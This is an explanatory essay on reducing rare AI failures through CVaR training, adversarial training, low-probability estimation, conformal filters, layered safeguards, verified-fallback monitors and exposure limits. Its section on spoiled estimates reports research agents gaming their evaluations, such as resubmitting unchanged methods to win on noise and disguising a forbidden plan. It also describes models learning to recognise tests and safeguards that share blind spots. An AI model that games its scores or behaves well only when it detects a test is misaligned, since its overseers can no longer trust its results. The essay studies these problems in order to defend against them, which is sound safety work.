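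CVaR looks awkward to train on, because the worst tenth of cases changes whenever the model changes. A formula avoids having to identify those cases. For any cutoff t, calculate

t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − α)

The lowest value over all t is the CVaR. For model A at α = 0.9, a cutoff of 10 gives 10 + 0.9/0.1 = 19, while cutoffs of 0 and 20 both give 28. A small increase in t raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(L > t)/(1 − α) times that amount, so the two changes cancel when a fraction 1 − α of losses exceed t. A training program can therefore adjust t along with the weights.

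The 99% CVaR gives losses in the worst 1% of cases a hundred times the weight they have in the average, but it does not add examples of them. The assistant's training data would still contain about one dangerous answer per 10 million conversations, so CVaR alone is of little use against a failure this rare.

### Searching for failures and training on them

Adversarial training uses examples that a red team finds by searching S for inputs on which the model does badly. The true objective is the worst loss anywhere in S, but the worst loss the red team finds may be far lower.

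*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this achieves when people do the searching. The researchers, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a system that added one sentence to short story excerpts and was never supposed to introduce an injury. A language model wrote the sentences, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to injure a character. Contractors wrote sentences describing injuries that the classifier accepted, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Contractors then edited sentences using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far.

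| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Contractors using the tool took twice as long to find failures, and the remaining failures were less blatant. But at that pace, 10,000 people each attacking the final classifier for an hour would still find about 23,000 failures, compared with 46,000 before.

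The ordinary test could not have revealed a modest improvement, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The low miss rate before adversarial training came largely from a very cautious threshold, at which the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. People rated the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones, because the system could replace a rejected sentence with a new one. An assistant that rejected a quarter of its good medical answers might not have equally good answers to replace them.

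The final attacks also resembled those used in training, so the doubled search times are not evidence of protection against new kinds of attack. Wu and Hilton cite earlier research in which robustness to one search method generally carried over poorly to others. The digit classifier that Webb and colleagues trained to withstand small changes eventually failed more often under larger ones.

### Whether the gains carry over

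More recent evidence on this comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. The agents worked on reducing one failure at a time in a small open model. The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

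For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and received scores on three to five benchmarks. A method's overall score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to succeed. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average would be 53%.

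For each failure, the researchers also used a second benchmark that the agents never saw. On all ten, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model. Selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial scenarios of one, three or five turns, those methods reduced nearly every failure at nearly every length. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

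This is good evidence that training on several different tests of a failure also improves results on new tests of the same failure. It provides little evidence about failures that nobody included in training. The improvements were also far from complete. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap. If a model fails 40% of the time, closing a quarter of the gap lowers its failure rate to 30%.

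All ten failures were common enough to measure on ordinary benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. One remedy they suggest, citing Angell and colleagues, is to estimate very low probabilities accurately enough to train against them.

### Lowering an estimate without an example

Wu and Hilton argue that training a model to lower its estimated failure probability generalises adversarial training. An importance sampling estimate depends only on prompts that caused a failure, so training can lower it only by changing the model's behaviour on those prompts, which is essentially adversarial training. If none of the sampled prompts causes a failure, the estimate is zero and training cannot lower it further.

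Failure probability can be estimated from a network's internal activity without finding a prompt that makes the model fail. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerous answer only when three internal conditions occur together, and each occurs independently in one of every 215 conversations. The failure probability is then (1/215)³, or about 10⁻⁷. A sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about 47 cases of each condition, but would have only a 0.1% chance of containing a dangerous answer. A program could still measure the three rates from that sample, multiply them, and train the model to make each condition rarer. Halving all three rates would cut the estimate to an eighth.

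The Alignment Research Center describes a version in which the red team picks the mean and spread of a normal distribution of inputs to make the estimated failure probability as high as possible. The developer then trains the model to lower that probability. The hope is to cover many more dangerous inputs than a red team could write down.

The organisation also imagines an AI system that guards a diamond with cameras. A skilled thief might tamper with the cameras and be caught only once in a trillion attempts. Nobody would have an example of such tampering to train on, but lowering the estimated probability of detectable tampering might still teach the system to protect its cameras.

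Wu and Hilton propose this kind of training but do not test it. In their experiments, the estimators that could be used to train against unseen failures were less accurate than importance sampling. Latent adversarial training, a related technique, also avoids searching for prompts that cause failures. It alters a model's internal activity directly and trains the model to behave well despite the changes.

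### Wu's training experiments

In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Wu (2025) trained networks on an estimate calculated from their weights. The networks had 24 to 90 parameters. Each took a list of four to eight random numbers and had to output the position of the second largest. For the list 0.2, 1.5, −0.5, 0.8, the correct answer is 4.

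Accuracy is difficult to train on directly. Each answer is either right or wrong, and a tiny change to the weights almost never turns one into the other, so the gradient is zero. Developers usually train instead on cross-entropy, a smooth loss that falls as the network gives the correct answer a higher probability. A failure that either happens or doesn't is difficult to train on for the same reason.

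Wu's estimator follows the distribution of inputs through the network as a collection of pieces, each approximated by a normal distribution. At every ReLU, it splits each piece into a part where the ReLU's input is positive and a part where it is negative. To keep the calculation manageable, it keeps only the 10,000 most probable pieces. The resulting estimate of accuracy changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a useful gradient.

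Wu first trained 16 networks on cross-entropy until they stopped improving, then trained them further on other objectives. One comparison objective was a smoothed version of accuracy measured on random samples.

| Further training on | Networks that improved | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the weights | 11 of 16 | +0.5 percentage points |
| Smoothed accuracy on samples | 14 of 16 | +1.6 percentage points |

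The sampled objective gave the better result on 13 of the 16 networks. When the lists had only three numbers, Wu could calculate accuracy exactly. For one such network, training on the exact value raised accuracy by 1.6 points, from 83.8% to 85.4%, compared with 0.9 points for the sampled objective.

These experiments show that an estimate calculated from weights can guide training, at least in tiny networks on a task for which Wu designed the estimator. But they estimate accuracy, which is easy to measure by sampling, so they don't test the main advantage claimed for such estimates, which is that they work for failures too rare to sample easily.

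### How training spoils an estimate

Training a model to lower an estimate of its failure probability can make the estimate misleading, even if it was accurate before. In the example with three internal conditions, the estimate multiplies how often each condition holds, while the danger comes from all three holding at once. Training might remove each condition from half of the conversations where it was present, all of them harmless. The estimate would fall to an eighth of its original value, but the assistant would still give one dangerous answer a day. The estimate relies on the conditions being independent, and the training would have made them dependent.

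Wu saw a similar effect when the estimator kept fewer pieces of the distribution. The estimator became a worse guide to accuracy, which Wu attributes to training that improved the largest pieces at the expense of smaller ones. This is worrying for rare failures because the prompts that cause them may well lie in the small pieces the estimator discards.

Random error can mislead a developer even when training does not exploit the estimator. Suppose a developer trains 150 versions of the assistant that all have the same failure rate, and estimates each rate with a typical error of a factor of three. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the lowest estimate will typically be about 18 times too low, so choosing that version makes the assistant look much safer without lowering its failure rate.

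Chen and colleagues' best methods came from searches of about this size, and they warn that the winning scores are biased upwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. Others imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers excluded these attempts, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

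A model may also learn to recognise the test. Developers can set up a realistic opportunity to misbehave and train the model not to take it. Wu warns that this might make the model better aligned or merely better at telling artificial situations from real ones. Either change would lower the measured failure rate.

### Keeping some evidence out of training

One remedy is to check the trained model with a second estimator that was not used in training or in choosing between versions. If the two estimators' errors are independent, the second estimate is free of the bias that comes from picking the luckiest of 150 versions. The check is more informative if the second estimator also uses a different method, so a developer who trains on internal estimates could check the result by importance sampling. Two estimators that both assume the three conditions are independent would make the same mistake,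 and two that share a grader would both miss the failures that the grader misses.

Chen and colleagues separated these roles in their main experiments. The agents optimised one set of benchmarks, and the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods and Petri as the final test. In later experiments, agents optimised Petri scores directly. One group trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65%, while the released model scored 72%. That result is weaker evidence of general improvement, because Petri was both the training target and the measure of success.

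A held-out check also loses value each time a developer uses it to reject a model and try again. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independently trained dangerous models passes. The developer can replace the check, but only while other good ones remain.

Another remedy is to withhold whole classes of failure from training. The assistant's developer might train on errors about painkillers and blood thinners, then test on errors about insulin. If insulin errors also became rarer, the training probably improved something more general than the model's answers about particular drugs. If the model originally made such errors on one insulin prompt in 1,000 and training halved that rate, testing 100,000 prompts before and after would find about 100 errors and then about 50, a clear difference. If the original rate were one in 10 million,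 the same comparison would need a billion prompts each time.

Developers can only withhold classes they already know about, and a model may generalise from painkillers to insulin without becoming safer on something quite different. Developers can separately test for side effects. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on all ten failures together in Claude, the researchers rejected methods that made any of the failures significantly worse, made the model more aware of being tested, or made it more likely to refuse harmless requests.

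### What each objective guarantees

Adversarial training mainly fixes known failures and similar ones. Optimizing CVaR is more general because it acts on any bad outcome in the data, whatever the cause. Penalizing the estimated probability of failure could be more general still because it can act on failures absent from the data, but only those the estimator can represent.

| Objective | Guarantee |
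|---|---|
| Average loss | The chance of a loss of at least x is no more than the average loss divided by x |
| Worst loss | None beyond the inputs checked, unless a proof covers the whole set |
| CVaR | The average loss stays at or below the CVaR if no prompt becomes more than 1/(1 − α) times as common |
| Penalty on an estimate | None, unless there is a bound on the estimator's error |

The first guarantee applies when losses are never negative. For model A, it puts the chance of a loss of 100 at no more than 2.8%, and the true chance is 1%. The CVaR guarantee covers some distribution shift. Model A's 90% CVaR is 19, so its average loss stays at or below 19 as long as no prompt becomes more than ten times as common. But if the rare prompt went viral and made up half of all traffic, the average could be above 50.

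Both guarantees require the finished model's true average or CVaR, which the developer has to estimate from data not used in training.

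## Safeguards around the model and the guarantees they carry

A developer can also make a product safer without retraining the model, by adding software that blocks some of the model's answers or limits their effects. Several of these safeguards come with a guarantee, which holds only if its assumptions are true.

### Setting a filter by conformal risk control

Suppose the assistant's filter gives every answer a danger score between 0 and 1 and replaces answers that score above a cutoff with a refusal. A lower cutoff stops more dangerous answers but also more good ones. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) sets the cutoff so that the expected loss is at most a chosen level α.

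The developer needs n calibration cases, which are conversations with answers that a grader has labelled. The loss is 1 if a dangerous answer reaches the user and 0 otherwise. The rule is to use the most lenient cutoff at which

(total loss on the n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The table applies the rule to 999 invented cases.

| Cutoff | Answers refused | Dangerous answers let through | Left side of the rule |
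|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 12 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 35 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 140 | 2 | 0.3% |

For a limit of 1%, the rule picks 0.8. The filter then stops 21 of the 30 dangerous answers and refuses 14 harmless ones.

The proof assumes that the calibration cases and the next conversation are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the developer knew all n + 1 losses, they could choose the most lenient cutoff that kept the average at or below α. The next conversation would be equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss would also be at most α. Because its loss is unknown, the rule counts it as 1, the worst possible value, which makes the cutoff at least as strict as the one the developer would choose if they knew every loss.

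The proof also assumes that a stricter cutoff never increases the loss for any individual case. But a refusal can increase the loss, for example when someone who needs urgent advice gets none. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They remedy this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that cutoff or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead uses a weaker assumption called stability, which roughly means that a single calibration case has little effect on the result.

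### The lowest limit that n cases can support

Even if no dangerous answer gets through in n calibration cases, the left side of the rule is 1/(n + 1), so the method cannot guarantee a lower limit than that. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes an equivalent condition in its version of the theorem. A limit of 10⁻⁷ requires 9,999,999 calibration cases, all free of failures at the chosen cutoff. With fewer cases, the rule selects the strictest setting, and the assistant refuses everything.

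The conformal guarantee needs ten million cases, which is one day of the assistant's traffic, whereas the 95% confidence bound from counting failures took three days. It needs fewer cases because it is weaker. It limits only the average loss over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out, the loss with any particular set can be higher. For example, a filter that lets dangerous answers through at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ has a 5% chance of letting none through in 10 million cases, and the developer would then release a product that fails at three times the limit.

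A test by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows how much results can vary. They set a 10% limit on the share of each intestinal polyp that an image model misses, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The share missed averaged 9.87% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so almost half of the splits probably exceeded 10%. Part of that spread comes from the small test sets.

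The guarantee is also an average over users. A 1% limit is still met if a tenth of users get dangerous answers 10% of the time and the others get none. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), which describes a method for removing doubtful claims from answers, warns that results for one group of users or one subject can differ significantly from the target.

### How much a filter has to refuse

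A developer may prefer to limit the error rate among the answers the model gives, leaving out refusals. If the model would be wrong in a share μ of cases when it answers everything, it must refuse at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them to meet a limit of α. The minimum is enough only if every refused answer would have been completely wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies this formula to models that pick out names in text. With a 10% limit, a model with 72 billion parameters and a 24% error rate must refuse at least 15.6% of cases, and one with 3 billion parameters and a 42% error rate must refuse at least 35.6%.

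When failures are rare, the minimum number of refusals needed to reduce them is tiny. A filter that could perfectly identify dangerous conversations would lower the assistant's failure rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ by refusing about 0.9 conversations a day. A more realistic filter might catch nine in ten dangerous answers but also refuse 1% of harmless ones, which means refusing 100,000 harmless answers a day to stop 0.9 dangerous ones. The number of harmless answers refused depends almost entirely on how well the danger score separates them from dangerous ones.

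### Limits on the worst outcomes

Related methods can limit VaR or CVaR instead of the average loss. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) does this when choosing between system prompts. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the chosen measure for each candidate prompt and discards those whose bound exceeds the limit.

One study tested 20 prompts for an 11-billion-parameter chatbot on 3,500 user queries. A classifier scored each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1. A prompt passed if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of answers would score 0.05 or lower. The most helpful prompt overall exceeded this limit on new queries. The most helpful prompt that passed stayed within the limit but scored lower on helpfulness. In one example, the model answered a request for help with a deadly attack when given the first of these prompts and refused it when given the second.

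Because this is a VaR limit, it places no restriction on the worst 7.5% of answers, or 750,000 a day on the assistant's traffic.

Zollo and colleagues also limited how unevenly quality was spread across a model's summaries of patients' medical questions. They used 500 cases and capped the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, at 0.33. The prompt that met this limit made the quality of the summaries more even but lower on average.

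Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a cheaper automated score to limit the CVaR of toxicity as people would rate it. They use prompts with human ratings to choose a cutoff for the automated score. The deployed program then draws answers until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer if none of a fixed set does.

The experiment used 10,000 prompts and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with limits between 0.15 and 0.35 on the average toxicity of the worst half, quarter or tenth of answers. This average, the CVaR, stayed within the limits when measured on prompts held out from calibration. The method requires extra computation, because if only a fifth of the answers to a prompt pass, the program needs five draws on average. It needed more draws when the limits were stricter or the automated scores agreed less well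 with the human ones.

The "human" ratings in this experiment came from another toxicity model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles disagreement among real people. The version that needs the fewest draws has only an asymptotic guarantee, which means it becomes accurate as the number of calibration prompts grows. The two alternatives tested have guarantees for any sample size, but both needed more draws.

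These limits are far too coarse for the assistant's rarest failures. A failure with a loss of 1 and a probability of 10⁻⁷ adds at most 10⁻⁶ to the average over the worst tenth of answers, which is negligible next to a limit of 0.15.

### When the conversations change

New conversations stop being exchangeable with old ones as soon as users or the product change, and even a new prompt format can be enough. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a cutoff meant to keep the error rate within 10% gave a rate of 7.8% when the prompt used more formal wording, but 20.3% when it asked the model to reason step by step. Recalibrating on answers to the step-by-step prompt lowered the rate to 6.7%.

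*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports similar problems in eight small models after changes to the randomness of their answers or the numerical precision of their weights, even though the questions came from the same distribution. A developer would therefore have to recalibrate after each such change, which for a limit of 10⁻⁷ means labelling another 10 million conversations.

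Reweighting the old cases can replace some of this labelling. Zollo and colleagues had 40,000 scored conversations from ordinary use and about 39,000 unscored prompts from a red team. They estimated how much more common each kind of prompt was among the red team's prompts and resampled the scored conversations to match. Without this correction, their upper bound on the median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the measured 0.00083. The corrected bound, 0.01541, held but was about 19 times the measured value. The method assumes that each prompt leads to the same distribution of losses as before, and it can't cover kinds of prompt that are missing from the old data.

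Another approach is to adjust the cutoff continually, making it stricter after each failure and slightly more lenient otherwise. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) apply a known result that the long-run failure rate then approaches α however the prompts change. After T conversations, the difference is at most

(max(α, 1 − α) + γ) / (γT)

where γ is the size of each adjustment. They had hoped to improve on this by giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one, but found no consistent gain over simpler methods.

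With γ = 0.01, this bound would take about a billion conversations, or a hundred days of the assistant's traffic, to fall to 10⁻⁷. The program would also need to receive the outcome of every conversation, and it reacts only after a failure. Kotte found that such adjustments helped when conditions changed gradually. When the data changed abruptly from one dataset to another, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases, with or without the adjustments.

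A safer response is to issue no certificate when the evidence is too weak. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates that promise both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of questions answered. In 1,024 simulated settings, its practical method issued only eight certificates, all correct. A version that knew exactly how the distribution had changed issued 583, also all correct. The practical method issued no certificate when the researchers tried to transfer a guarantee from one set of reading questions to another set based on news articles.

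A developer who can bound how much the distribution changes can add that bound to the promised failure rate. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* proves that the expected failure rate rises by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. If 1% of the assistant's conversations are of a new kind, this distance can be 0.01, which would raise a promised limit of 10⁻⁷ to about 1%.

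### Filters that miss the same answers

Developers often use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for this approach, known as defence in depth, because no single safety technique is reliable enough.

If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous answers independently, they both miss 0.01%. Now suppose a tenth of each filter's misses are on answers that both are bound to miss. The shared part is 0.1%, and the remaining 0.9% of each filter's misses coincide only by chance:

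0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108

The combined miss rate is about 0.11%, eleven times higher than under independence. If an assistant produces one dangerous answer a day, one would get through every two and a half years instead of every 27 years. A third filter with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared 0.1% would remain.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different safeguards for an AI agent failed to block the same actions. The safeguards check each action before the agent carries it out. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules, and four were language models acting as judges. The test contained 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked.

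| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each | Expected to be missed by both if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The two models together missed about as many actions as 1.3 independent models would. The misses of the rules and the model were close to independent, but with only seven shared misses, the true rate of shared misses could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

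A safeguard's accuracy when used alone poorly predicted how much it added to the others. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses, but it caught nothing that any combination of three models had let through. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap between models, depending on the method of measurement, to some actions being hard for any safeguard to judge. The data are not sufficient to identify the cause of the rest.

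The test included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, so these rates do not describe deliberate attacks. The rates also depend on the kind of action, and the rules missed 52.9% of a set of actions from outside their intended area.

Other fields have met the same problem. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that redundant barriers are not necessarily independent. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, identifies software faults shared by identical copies as the main such concern in nuclear plants' digital controls. The usual defence is to use different designs. Yang's results suggest that this also works for AI agents, at least when one safeguard is a language model and the other is not.

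A developer needs many dangerous answers to measure the overlap. If the combined miss rate is 0.11%, measuring it to within 10% would take about 90,000 dangerous answers.

### Monitors with a verified fallback

In robotics and aviation, engineers can sometimes guarantee safety without knowing how often the learned part fails. They use the Simplex architecture, which has three parts, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes:

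- A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system and needs no guarantee.
- A simpler fallback controller can keep the system safe, and engineers have verified that it does.
- A decision module monitors the system and switches to the fallback before it is too late.

Suppose a neural network drives a delivery robot towards a wall at speed v. The motor can accelerate it by at most a, its brakes slow it by b, and the monitor checks its position every T seconds. The monitor may leave the network in control only if the distance to the wall is more than

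vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The first two terms are the furthest the robot can travel before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a = 1, b = 2 and T = 0.1, the monitor must brake if 1.31 metres or less remain. If the robot starts at a safe distance, the same reasoning applies at every check, so it never hits the wall, whatever the network does.

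The proof uses no information about the network, but it relies on the sensors, brakes and monitor. If a wet floor halved the braking force, the robot could hit the wall at about 1.5 metres per second. The proof also does not ensure that the robot reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems for cars focus on local safety, such as avoiding collisions, and not on whether the car can still complete its route.

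*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback only has to maintain or restore safety, not match the learned controller's abilities, so it can be simple enough to verify. The monitor needs verification too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that some systems use an unverified neural network to decide when to intervene, which leaves no guarantee of correctness.

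*GURU* lists flight control and spacecraft among the applications. A chat assistant is harder to protect this way because nobody has a formula for how close a conversation is to causing an injury. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems. The software can guarantee that no change goes ahead without approval, but there is still some probability that an approved change is unsafe.

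The assistant's obvious fallback is to refuse, but refusing is not always safe for someone who needs help. For the maximum-dose rule described earlier, the assistant could instead fall back on the entry in the vetted database.

### Limits on exposure

Exposure limits restrict what a product can do, where it is available or how many people can use it. They can bound the severity of a failure even if nobody knows its probability. If software outside the model enforces permissions, an agent without permission to delete hospital records can't delete them, whatever it tries. It could still leak any records it can read.

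A spending cap has to cover the total spent by all copies of an agent. If 1,000 copies can each make 100 payments a day of up to $500 each, a shared flaw could lose $50 million in a day. A cap of $100,000 a day on all the copies together holds whether or not their failures are independent.

Developers can also limit the conditions in which a system operates. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes adapting the operational design domain from self-driving cars. An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads and weather for a car. Khlaaf argues that the risks of general-purpose models are intractable to evaluate without such a description, because the models have too many possible uses.

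The assistant's developer could, for instance, exclude questions about children's doses. That limit would depend on software recognising these questions, and it may miss some. One bad answer on a permitted topic could still lead to a death, because permission settings don't control what a user does with advice.

A staged release also limits exposure. If 1% of the assistant's traffic goes to the new version for a week, a failure with a rate of 10⁻⁴ occurs about 70 times instead of 7,000. Staging works well for failures that are frequent enough to show up early. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁶ has a 50% chance of not occurring that week. After full release, it would occur ten times a day.

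### What each guarantee depends on

| Safeguard | Main assumption | Evidence that the guarantee has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff set by conformal risk control | New conversations are exchangeable with the calibration cases | The loss in newly labelled traffic is clearly above the limit |
| Limit on VaR or CVaR | Calibration cases come from the same distribution as new ones | A new labelled sample has a VaR or CVaR clearly above the limit |
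| Continually adjusted cutoff | The program learns the outcome of every conversation | Complaints reveal failures that the program never recorded |
| Several filters | The developer knows how often their misses coincide | More answers get past all the filters than predicted |
| Monitor with a verified fallback | The sensors, the monitor and the model of the system are accurate | The system enters an unsafe state, or behaves in a way the model rules out |
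| Exposure limit | Nothing can bypass the limit | One action exceeds the limit |

Evidence against a guarantee can take very different amounts of time to appear. A single payment above $500 disproves a $500 cap, and an accurate payment log would show it immediately. Engineers can check a robot's fallback before any accident by comparing its actual braking distances with the ones in the proof.

A conformal limit of 10⁻⁷ allows the assistant one dangerous answer a day on average, so a single failure doesn't disprove the limit. If the rate rose to 10⁻⁶ and the developer graded 1% of conversations, the first dangerous answer would take ten days on average to appear in the graded sample. Dangerous answers that all the filters miss can stay hidden for longer, and the developer has to learn about them from injury reports, user complaints or a grader that works differently from the filters.
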